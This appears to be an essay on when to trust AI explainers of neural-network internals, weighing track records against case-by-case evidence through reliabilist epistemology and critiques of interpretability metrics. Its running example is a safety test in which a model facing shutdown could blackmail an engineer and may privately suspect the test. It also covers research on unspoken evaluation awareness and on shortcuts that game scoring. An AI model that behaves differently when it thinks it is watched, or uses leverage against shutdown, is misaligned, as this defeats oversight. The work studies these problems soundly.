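# Track records and case-by-case evidence as grounds for trusting AI explainers of neural networks

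## What AI explainers do and why trusting them is a problem

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. At first, researchers looked at what a part of a network responded to and wrote down what it seemed to do. In recent years they have given more of that work to language models. An *explainer* is an AI system that produces a natural-language account of what some part or state of a neural network does or represents, and the *target model* is the network under study. Companies already use explainers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research announcement from the developer of the Claude models, describes the use of explainers in safety audits of two models before release.

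Nobody can check most of what explainers write, so people need a way to decide when to believe it. They could trust an explainer because it has usually been right when they could verify its answers, or they could require separate evidence for each explanation.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers called an *activation* for each token. A neuron is a single unit in the network that outputs one number. Most neurons respond in several quite different contexts, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one thing.

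Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break activations into parts. It reconstructs each activation through a much wider layer, in which almost every unit is kept at zero. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an activation h with D entries becomes a code z = f(W₁h + b₁) with K entries, where K is far larger than D. A decoder then turns the code into an approximation of the original activation, ĥ = g(W₂z + b₂). The entries of z are called *features*. One autoencoder in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had 131,000 features, and in all the paper's autoencoders fewer than 60 were active at a time. Many features track something a person would recognise, but training doesn't name them, so someone has to write the names.

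### Three kinds of explainer

The simplest explainer labels one neuron or feature from examples. Paulo and colleagues show a language model 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, with the tokens that activate the feature marked and the activation strengths listed after each excerpt. The model then writes a phrase or sentence as the label. It labeled a feature active on "will return to", "circle back" and "retreat" as words for movement and change, often a return or a reversal. The choice of excerpts affects the label. Excerpts with the strongest activations yield specific labels that miss the feature's weaker uses, while a sample from the whole range of activations can yield labels too broad to be useful. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no excerpts. It injects the feature's own direction (its column in the decoder) into a language model and trains the later layers to describe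 it.

A more elaborate explainer is an agent that runs experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 twenty prompts for a task and a list of the target model's components that matter for it. Most were attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For each component, the agent repeatedly read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could look at which tokens a head attends to, or swap in the component's output from a different prompt and see how the target model's answer changed. After an average of about 14 tool calls, it returned a short description of the component's function and a summary of the evidence. A further step grouped components with similar functions.

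The explainers that matter most here describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* takes one or more activations and a question, and returns an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the target model to do this, adding the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) takes a single activation and no question. Its verbalizer writes four or five snippets of text about the activation, and during training a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give more weight to such unprompted text than to an oracle's answer, because a question can help the oracle guess a plausible answer.

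All of these can fail. In 2023 the AI company OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that over 1,000, roughly a third of one percent, reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is best. Karvonen and colleagues tested a much newer explainer on models that hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Their oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier interpretability method managed just 4%. They add that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the presence of a concept in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and an oracle can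 lack that ability even when the concept is present.

### Why people cannot check everything

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. A person who gave each label one minute would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, and a minute is enough to read a label but hardly to test it. NLAs are wordier. They produce about 500 tokens per activation, so an explanation of every position in a 10,000-token transcript would run to five million tokens. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard full coverage as impractical beyond about that length, on grounds of cost alone.)

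More careful AI explainers don't remove the problem, because careful testing takes a lot of resources. *AnyBottle* (2026) discusses MAIA, an agent that designs and runs experiments on a concept before settling on a description, and describes it as practical for a handful of concepts but impractical for a dictionary of thousands. Somebody has to decide which explanations to test properly and what to do with the rest.

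### Claims about the input and claims about internal state

A single explanation can mix well-supported claims with unsupported ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records. If the output includes the claim that the passage concerns the Joseon dynasty, anyone with the passage can confirm it. The output did include the false claim that the passage refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of annals. This is a *confabulation*, a specific claim that nothing in the input or the activation supports, and a reader with the passage can quickly catch it.

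Labels for features and descriptions of components take more work to check, but a researcher can run new text through the model and see whether the feature or component responds as described. Haklay and colleagues did this with an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, that human experts had described as attending to the previous token. Over 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Published human descriptions are therefore also an imperfect standard for judging explanations, though this one could be tested.

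The claim that the model believes it is being tested cannot be checked against the passage, since the same words might or might not have made the model suspicious. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, consider the obvious other ways to check and find that none of them works. A researcher can ask the model afterwards, but the question changes the input and may itself lead the model to recognise the test. Knowing whether the prompt came from a benchmark or ordinary user traffic doesn't show what the model believed, because it may have taken a benchmark item for an ordinary request. The model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

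When an explainer claims that a model suspects it is being tested, there is no known correct answer to compare the claim with. There can still be evidence, because a model that suspects a test should differ in some detectable way from one that doesn't. Vague explanations can't be checked even in this way. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

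### A model that privately suspects a test

The running example comes from an Anthropic safety test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail. In a simulated setting, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, the model does not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning does not mention a test. But an NLA explanation of an activation from that transcript includes the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

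The explainer reports that the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. If the report is true, the model's restraint is poor evidence of how it would behave with a real engineer. If the researchers believe the report and it is false, they wrongly discard a reassuring result. They have to decide how to treat the report, and the explainer's track record and the evidence in this case give them different reasons to believe it.

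On the *track-record ground*, a person may believe an explanation because its explainer has usually been right on cases that someone could verify. This requires a set of *known-answer cases*, which are test cases whose correct explanation someone fixed in advance, either by building it in or by establishing it independently. The new explanation must also be of the same kind as those cases, but nothing else about it matters.

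Under the *case-by-case ground*, a person may believe an explanation only because of checkable evidence for that explanation itself. Evidence here means a result that would probably have been different if the explanation were false. The explainer's track record is irrelevant, so a person may believe even a bad explainer's lucky guess if the evidence for it is good.

An explanation can satisfy either ground without the other. The table shows how, with invented variants of the blackmail report.

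| | Evidence exists for this report | No evidence exists for this report |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainer usually right on similar known-answer cases** | Both grounds. The explainer has a good record on planted suspicions, and here the reported suspicion fades when researchers make the scenario more realistic. | Track-record ground only. The record is just as good, but this report is one of thousands that nobody has followed up. |
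| **Explainer often wrong, or never tested** | Case-by-case ground only. A new explainer with no record reports suspicion, and researchers confirm it by separate experiments on the same transcript. | Neither ground. A new explainer reports suspicion, and the only thing in its favour is that the report sounds plausible. |

Real cases come close to the mixed cells. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. The NLA's tendency to invent details mattered much less once they had found the data.

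Haklay and colleagues replaced a growing share of their agent's experimental results with shuffled ones on a well-known circuit (a set of components that together perform a task). The agent's agreement with the published analysis barely fell until more than about 70% of the results were shuffled. The agent may still have detected the underlying pattern. But Claude Opus 4.1 could also recite the circuit from memory, so a good score does not show that the experiments supported each description.

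### What each side would need

Someone who defends the blackmail report on the explainer's track record needs other cases in which it is known whether the model was suspicious, including many in which it was not. Those cases must involve the same explainer and comparable scenarios. Success with secret words or Korean dynasties is a different kind of record, and a sceptic would question whether it carries over.

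Donnelly and colleagues tried to build such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign therefore provides the correct answer for each prompt. They asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and scored it by AUC, the probability that the oracle ranks a random case with the sign above a random case without it (0.5 is chance). The best version of the question reached a median of 0.632 across four benchmarks, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the version by its score. When they picked the version for the base model in the same way, it reached 0.580 without any oracle training.

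This record is weak, but it also concerns a different kind of suspicion. The sign was associated with the cues of an exam question (a correlation of 0.42 with the base model's own remarks about test questions). Its correlation with suspicion about the intent behind a request, which is the kind in the blackmail report, was slightly negative. On a benchmark of agentic misalignment scenarios, which are much closer to the blackmail test, the sign appeared in under 1% of answers even when the prompt announced an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues also did not test NLAs. Their result is a reason to doubt that oracles can detect unspoken suspicion in general, but it hardly changes the credibility of the report about the model that did not blackmail Kyle.

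Someone who defends case-by-case evidence can ignore all of this and go to the transcript. If the model suspects a test because the scenario looks staged, a less staged version should weaken the signs of suspicion. If suspicion explains why the model refrains from blackmail, suppressing that suspicion inside the model should make blackmail more likely. A different method applied to the same activation should find something similar. Anthropic similarly says its researchers try to corroborate NLA findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

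The hard part is finding evidence that supports suspicion over the closest alternative explanations. An activation might encode that a text is *about* testing, or resembles a test, without the model believing that it is in one. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of suspicion to 50 ordinary coding transcripts, it flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

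## The reliabilist argument for trusting an explainer

*Process reliabilism* supports trusting an explainer on its track record. It is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. If this view is correct and the NLA is reliable, researchers might be justified in believing its report about the blackmail test without further evidence from the transcript. They might not even need to know that the NLA is reliable, and much of the dispute is about this claim.

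### Goldman's process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) contains the original version of reliabilism. Goldman observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as guesswork and wishful thinking, often lead to false beliefs, while those they regard as good, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to true ones. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process, which means one that tends to produce true beliefs.

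A process that produces 100 beliefs, 80 of them true, has a truth ratio of 0.8. Goldman doesn't say what ratio is high enough, because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point. He doesn't require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpses it from far away, since distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman leaves open whether the relevant ratio is the process's actual long-run ratio or the ratio it would have across realistic circumstances.

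Reasoning needs a separate rule, since even flawless reasoning can reach a false conclusion from false premises. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true. A conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it starts from are justified.

The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, let alone why. Goldman's example is a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten what it was. The belief is still justified, although the person can no longer defend it. Philosophers call this kind of theory *externalist*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* describes *internalism* as the view that a person's own internal states or reasons completely determine whether a belief is justified.

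### Applying the theory to an explainer

Suppose a researcher reads the NLA's sentence about a "constructed scenario" and comes to believe that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Which process produced her belief?

Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. For him, the process starts when the text reaches her eyes, so it doesn't include the NLA, which would be the obvious candidate. How reliable the process is then depends on how we describe it. "Believing what a screen displays" isn't reliable, but "believing whatever this NLA reports" is as reliable as the NLA.

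Goldman discusses a process of almost exactly this second form, in which someone believes whatever the Pope asserts and the Pope is infallible. The process is perfectly reliable, yet Goldman thinks people would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He suggests that only *content-neutral* processes count, meaning processes that can take inputs with any content. A rule that applies only to beliefs of the form "the Pope asserts that p" fails this condition, and so does a rule for "the NLA reports that p".

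That leaves ordinary inductive reasoning. The researcher believes that the NLA has usually been right in similar cases, sees that it reports suspicion here, and concludes that the model was probably suspicious. This way of reasoning works equally well for popes, thermometers and NLAs. However, its inputs are beliefs, so her conclusion is justified only if she is already justified in believing that the NLA has usually been right. Understood this way, Goldman's theory gives her no way around measuring the NLA's record. (Content neutrality is only a suggestion in his paper, and a reliabilist could drop it. Anyone who does so needs another way to deal with the Pope.)

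### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies Goldman's formula to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to inspect. Its *computational reliabilism* treats the computer as the process. A person's belief in a claim about a simulation's results is justified if the belief results from a reliable simulation.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of methods that have worked or failed, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program correctly implements its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements. Robustness analysis looks for results that differently built models share. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations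 and the travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the population model had 5% to 10% more people infected. For the blackmail report, the nearest thing to robustness analysis would be finding that a differently trained explainer also reports suspicion from the same activation.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to scientific algorithms, including machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. The grounds for calling an algorithm reliable are *reliability indicators*, such as methods, measurements, expertise and research practices. An indicator type is a category of indicators, and an indicator token is one item in that category. Durán's examples include BenevolentAI, a system that proposed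 the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. He doesn't discuss explainers like the NLA, but his three indicator types apply to them fairly easily.

| Indicator type | Tokens in Durán's examples | A possible token for the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation against data from earlier patients | Its share of correct reports on models with planted suspicions |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Biomedical theories and expert knowledge built into BenevolentAI | A definition of suspicion that separates believing one is in a test from processing text about tests |
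| Social construction of reliability | The debate among doctors over baricitinib's risks for some patients | Attempts by outside groups to replicate its findings or find its errors |

Only the first row resembles a track record, and Durán thinks good technical performance is necessary but not enough. His main example is a face classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, some of people wanted for or convicted of crimes, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct answers.) When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original classifier had picked up some real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that the classifier's output justifies believing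 that a person is a criminal, because its two categories have no connection to law, criminal psychology or social research on crime.

This seems to conflict with his definition. If the classifier's outputs were mostly true, it would be reliable, and people would be justified in believing them. I think the better reply is that matching the labels didn't make the outputs true. The labels recorded whether a person was wanted or convicted, but the outputs were presented as claims about what kind of person a face belonged to. Explainers can have the same problem. An oracle could perfectly predict the sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model, which was correlated with exam-question cues, and still be no good at detecting the kind of suspicion described in the blackmail report.

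Durán also allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well with cancer patients in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. He concedes that he has no complete account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so two researchers could agree on every entry in the last column of the table and still disagree about whether to believe the NLA.

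### Being reliable and being shown reliable

Suppose two laboratories have identical copies of an explainer that is reliable about suspicion. One has tested it on 200 models or prompts with known answers and found it right on 180. The other has never tested it. If reliability alone justifies belief, both are justified in believing the next report, though only the first can say why. Now suppose instead that the explainer is unreliable and the 200 tests were badly designed. On the same view, the first laboratory's belief is unjustified, even though it still has a record of 180 out of 200.

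A measured record is therefore evidence of reliability, not reliability itself. Using it as evidence requires good reason to think that the known answers were correct, that the judge scored the reports properly, and that the new report is similar to the ones in the test. If any of these conditions fails, the record loses its value as evidence, even if the explainer is reliable.

Goldman draws the same distinction in a note about an imaginary world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. If people there had learned from experience that wishful thinking works, and relied on that, their beliefs would be uncontroversially justified. The hard case for him is people who believe what they wish without having learned this. Most people who use explainers would want to be like the first group and have experience that supports their trust.

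Durán and Formanek want their theory to cover both. A scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's results without first justifying the method. But if she claims that a particular verification procedure is reliable, they think she has to give reasons for it, which Goldman's theory does not demand. That amounts to a chain of reliable processes, and they say openly that they cannot answer where it ends. (Letting an explainer grade its own reports won't end it, since a bad explainer could give itself full marks.)

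Another difficulty, which Goldman mentions only in passing, is that several fairly reliable processes in a row can be very unreliable together. To conclude correctly that Opus 4.6 refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, a researcher needs an accurate report from the NLA, a correct reading of it, and a correct judgment that the suspicion affected what the model did. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A 90% track record for the NLA would cover only the first step.

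### Norman and Truetemp

The philosophers Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer invented cases in which a belief comes from a reliable process and still seems unjustified. BonJour's Norman is a reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or impossible, and no evidence that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York. In Lehrer's case, a device that a surgeon secretly implanted in Mr. Truetemp's head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without wondering where they come from.

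BonJour argues against the externalist idea that there must be a reason why a belief is likely to be true, but that the believer need not have "any cognitive grasp at all of this reason" (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). From the point of view of Norman, the clairvoyant in BonJour's example, he might as well be guessing. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts the clairvoyance problem among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory and takes it to show that reliable belief formation isn't sufficient for justification.

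Goldman's 1979 paper already contains one reply, in its discussion of a related case. Jones has genuine memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones still believes his memories. Goldman agrees that these beliefs are unjustified, and he adds to the theory the condition that no other reliable process was available to the person that would have led him to give up the belief. He mainly has in mind recalling evidence one already has and thinking through what it implies.

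This may not answer the case of Norman, who has no contrary evidence to recall. A reliabilist could say that anyone who suddenly has a belief about the President's whereabouts, and no idea how he came by it, ought to notice that something is odd. But that would concede that a lot depends on the believer's own perspective. Zalabardo concedes less in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, where he argues that BonJour's arguments pose no real threat to externalism because they rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

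For explainers, I think Jones is the more useful case. A researcher who reads an NLA's report knows where it came from and knows that NLAs invent details. If thinking about this properly would lead her to suspend judgement, her belief in the blackmail report is unjustified on Goldman's amended theory, even if the NLA is excellent at detecting suspicion. But Goldman does not think that people must always gather new evidence, so the researcher could be justified without rerunning the scenario in a more realistic form. A defender of the case-by-case ground would not accept that.

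There is also a practical reason to ask for more than Norman has. Goldman resisted requiring people to have reliable beliefs about where their beliefs come from, partly because animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs. Laboratories, however, can keep records and run tests, and other people rely on what they publish. Even someone who thinks Norman's beliefs are justified would probably not want a safety audit to depend on them.

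### Which process is reliable?

Only a type of process can be right 80% of the time, because a single event has one result, which is either true or false. But every event belongs to many types, whose reliability can differ enormously. Goldman called this a "critical problem" and did not solve it. It is now known as the *generality problem*, mostly because of *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998).

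In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that forms her belief belongs to several types, including seeing, judging from the shape of leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally bad at the last of these, although the obstruction here is window glass, which doesn't block Smith's view. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified. A solution must give plausible verdicts and be principled, so that nobody can choose the type case by case to get the desired answer. It also can't covertly rely on something other than reliability, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" the relevant type. They consider the prospects for such a solution "worse than bleak".

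The blackmail report has the same problem. It can be classed as something an NLA wrote, or more narrowly as something an NLA wrote about a model's beliefs, from one layer, in a staged scenario. Suppose an NLA makes 1,000 claims. 900 concern the topic of the text, and 855 of those are true. The other 100 concern what the model believes, and 40 of those are true. The report then comes from a process that is right 89.5% of the time and also from one that is right 40% of the time. A narrow enough type contains only this report. (Statisticians have a closely related problem in choosing a reference class.) Goldman's content-neutral processes don't help, because the two groups of claims differ in their content.

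William Alston proposed that each process belongs to something like a natural kind, a type as fundamental to it as being human is to a person. Conee and Feldman reply that a process belongs to several natural kinds at once, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and perhaps a face-recognition process. Still, the idea is attractive for explainers. An NLA might write "this feels like a constructed scenario" because it decoded suspicion from the activation, or because it decoded the topic and guessed the rest. It seems right that these are different processes and that only the reliability of the one that operated matters. But somebody would have to interpret the explainer to find out which one that was.

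Juan Comesaña offers another proposal, arguing that any theory of justification needs an account of what it is to base a belief on something, and that this account will also pick out the relevant type of process. Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that the proposal fails and gives reliabilism further wrong verdicts. He thinks that *evidentialism*, the view that a belief's justification depends on the evidence for it, has no parallel problem.

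Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that reliabilists are not the only ones who face this problem. His main example resembles the way laboratories would like to use explainers. Sandra, a doctor, has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a short decision tree based on blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm, and she knows that it does better than doctors do. Her belief about the patient is surely justified, partly because she knows the tree is reliable. But her judgement also belongs to many other types of process. An internalist who considers her belief justified has to explain why the tree's reliability is the one that matters, just as a reliabilist does.

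Sandra's choice of the decision tree does not settle the matter. In Bishop's example, Paula spends an afternoon doing a few thousand simple sums and the last five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends the optimistic beliefs by saying that they come from a very reliable process, namely whatever produced her beliefs between noon and five. A laboratory would be doing the same if it defended a claim about hidden suspicion by citing its explainer's accuracy over all claims, most of them about the topic of a text. Fixing the type of claim before scoring would stop anyone from choosing a flattering type afterwards, but it would not show that the chosen type was the right one.

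In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) responds to Bishop by distinguishing the problem specific to process reliabilism from the demands his examples place on other theories. Even if Conee is right, people who rely on a measured record still need to give some account of which process they mean, because they cite the reliability of that process as their reason for believing its next output. Someone who checks a report by experiment may need to do the same if her only reason to trust the experiment is that experiments like it usually work.

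### Trust without transparency

According to Durán's computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without tracing how the algorithm produced it. Durán presents this as an alternative to transparency, but using an explainer involves both. Researchers use an NLA to look inside Opus 4.6 rather than rely on its good behaviour alone. The NLA is itself opaque, so they have to rely on it to make Opus 4.6 somewhat more transparent.

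Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also defends trust without full transparency. He argues against Koskinen (2023), who starts *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* from the widely accepted view that collaborative science needs trust, not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Peters quotes her as arguing that if nobody can explain on request how an AI system classified its data, trust in the researcher who used it has no rational basis. He answers that human minds are opaque too. Scientists can't give a complete and accurate account of what led them to a judgement, so a standard this strict would rule out trusting any scientist.

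That is a good argument against demanding full transparency, but it does not show that a track record is enough, and Peters explicitly denies claiming that verified reliability is sufficient. Besides accuracy, he wants experts to validate the system, scientists to take part in its design, and developers to monitor and constrain it. He also wants explanations of its outputs that are understandable, plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful to what the system did. His example of good justification is a neuroradiologist who points to the amyloid plaques on a patient's scan, describes her training and mentions that her past classifications were highly accurate. Only her past accuracy is a track record, while the plaques are evidence about this particular patient.

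The demand for faithful explanations is awkward to apply to an NLA, because the NLA's output is already an explanation. Taken literally, the demand requires explaining why the NLA wrote what it wrote. Peters's practical advice is easier to apply. He recommends comparing several methods, and changing or hiding the features that an explanation highlights to see whether the system's output changes. These are checks on individual explanations, so his position is closer to the case-by-case ground than one would expect from his title.

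Duede (2022) goes further and argues that past reliability cannot by itself justify relying on deep learning models, whether that means the record of deep learning in general or a particular model's performance on data it was not trained on. Durán would not go that far, but he too writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", since for him it is a propensity to produce true outputs.

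*Of Opaque Oracles* argues, against Koskinen, that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it. Its example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins. The example is favourable because scientists can check the predictions against structures determined by experiment. Researchers have to construct cases in which they know the answer before they can make a similar check for the suspicion in the blackmail report.

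## How a track record is measured and what inflates it

A record such as "180 right out of 200" depends on who chose the 200 cases and how they decided which answers were right. Researchers mostly check an explanation by using it to predict activations, by comparing it with a published analysis by human experts, or by testing the explainer on a network they built to have known workings. An explainer can score well on any of these tests without learning much about the target model.

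### Predicting activations from a label

When OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, it also needed an automatic way to score the labels. GPT-4 first read excerpts of text together with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and some excerpts without activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens in all excerpts:

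r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 6 and 0, r is about 0.94. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced two tests that need less. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and an excerpt and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label.

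A common score for both is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on excerpts where the feature is active and its accuracy on excerpts where it isn't. A typical test has 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones. A model that always answers yes would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

### A rule that ignores the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines how well one can do on the fuzzing test without the label. It uses data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for features of open models.

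Suppose a feature has the label "words about returning" (the example is invented, but the layout is Neuronpedia's). The software cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation in the middle. In one of them the ninth token is "back". The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the strongest, so it marks "back" and perhaps the token after it. An inactive excerpt, say about tax law, has no peak, so the software marks random positions. But it restarts the random number generator each time, so every inactive excerpt for this feature has marks in the same places, perhaps on tokens 2, 6, 12 and 15. The scoring model is supposed to compare the marked words with the label, but it could get both excerpts right by answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked.

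Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. The strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the active excerpts. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

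Neuronpedia did not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version of it had produced the data. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. If those positions were random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, so its lead would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so its score would still be 0.969.

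The language models may not have used the shortcut. For each of three scoring models, Chen found only 16 excerpts in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models rarely made the same mistake. However, they did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well, perhaps because they used the count or because those features are easier. Chen also used simulation scores for 49 features to test whether a similar shortcut changes which features rank highest. The features ranked similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.732). So a fuzzing score of 0.84 on these data is poor evidence that the labels are good, but the published rankings may still be roughly right.

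### Which excerpt or which word

OpenAI's simulation data have a related weakness. The file for each neuron lists the five excerpts with the strongest activations first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token, and got an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator, which had read the labels, got 0.160. (It did not see the excerpts in this order, so it cannot have used the trick. Chen also thought of this rule only after seeing the data.)

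The score allows this because it mixes two skills, and a standard identity separates them:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The term r_w measures how well the simulator picks out the right tokens within an excerpt, and r_b how well it picks out the right excerpts. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each excerpt's average activation for every token in it would score exactly η. In OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. A label that helps the simulator recognise texts about cooking, but not the words the neuron responds to, might therefore still produce a respectable pooled correlation.

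Chen then built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, using 64-token excerpts cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. With the real labels, it reached a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features. With labels shuffled between features it reached 0.013, and the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, gave 0.015. Picking the right tokens within excerpts accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also did better with the real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019), so the labels do contain real information about the features.

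Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's own excerpts, with 0.478 on the same features. The two sets of excerpts also differ in length and in the proportion of active ones, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference. Chen measured the shortcut's effect more directly by training a small network on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict activations. It scored 0.526 on features outside its training data. An identical network trained with blank labels scored 0.438, so most of the information the network used was in the excerpts themselves.

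Giving inactive excerpts the same pattern of marks as active ones could repair the fuzzing test. Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks in active and inactive excerpts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pattern in common. For such a rule to score 0.979, TV must be at least 0.958. If the marks are matched, no such rule can beat 0.5 on average. Chen derived this repair but did not build the repaired test.

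### Good scores for networks that learned nothing

Even when a score depends on the label, it may not show what people think it shows. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models from the open Pythia family and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The features of these random copies can't reflect anything learned in training.

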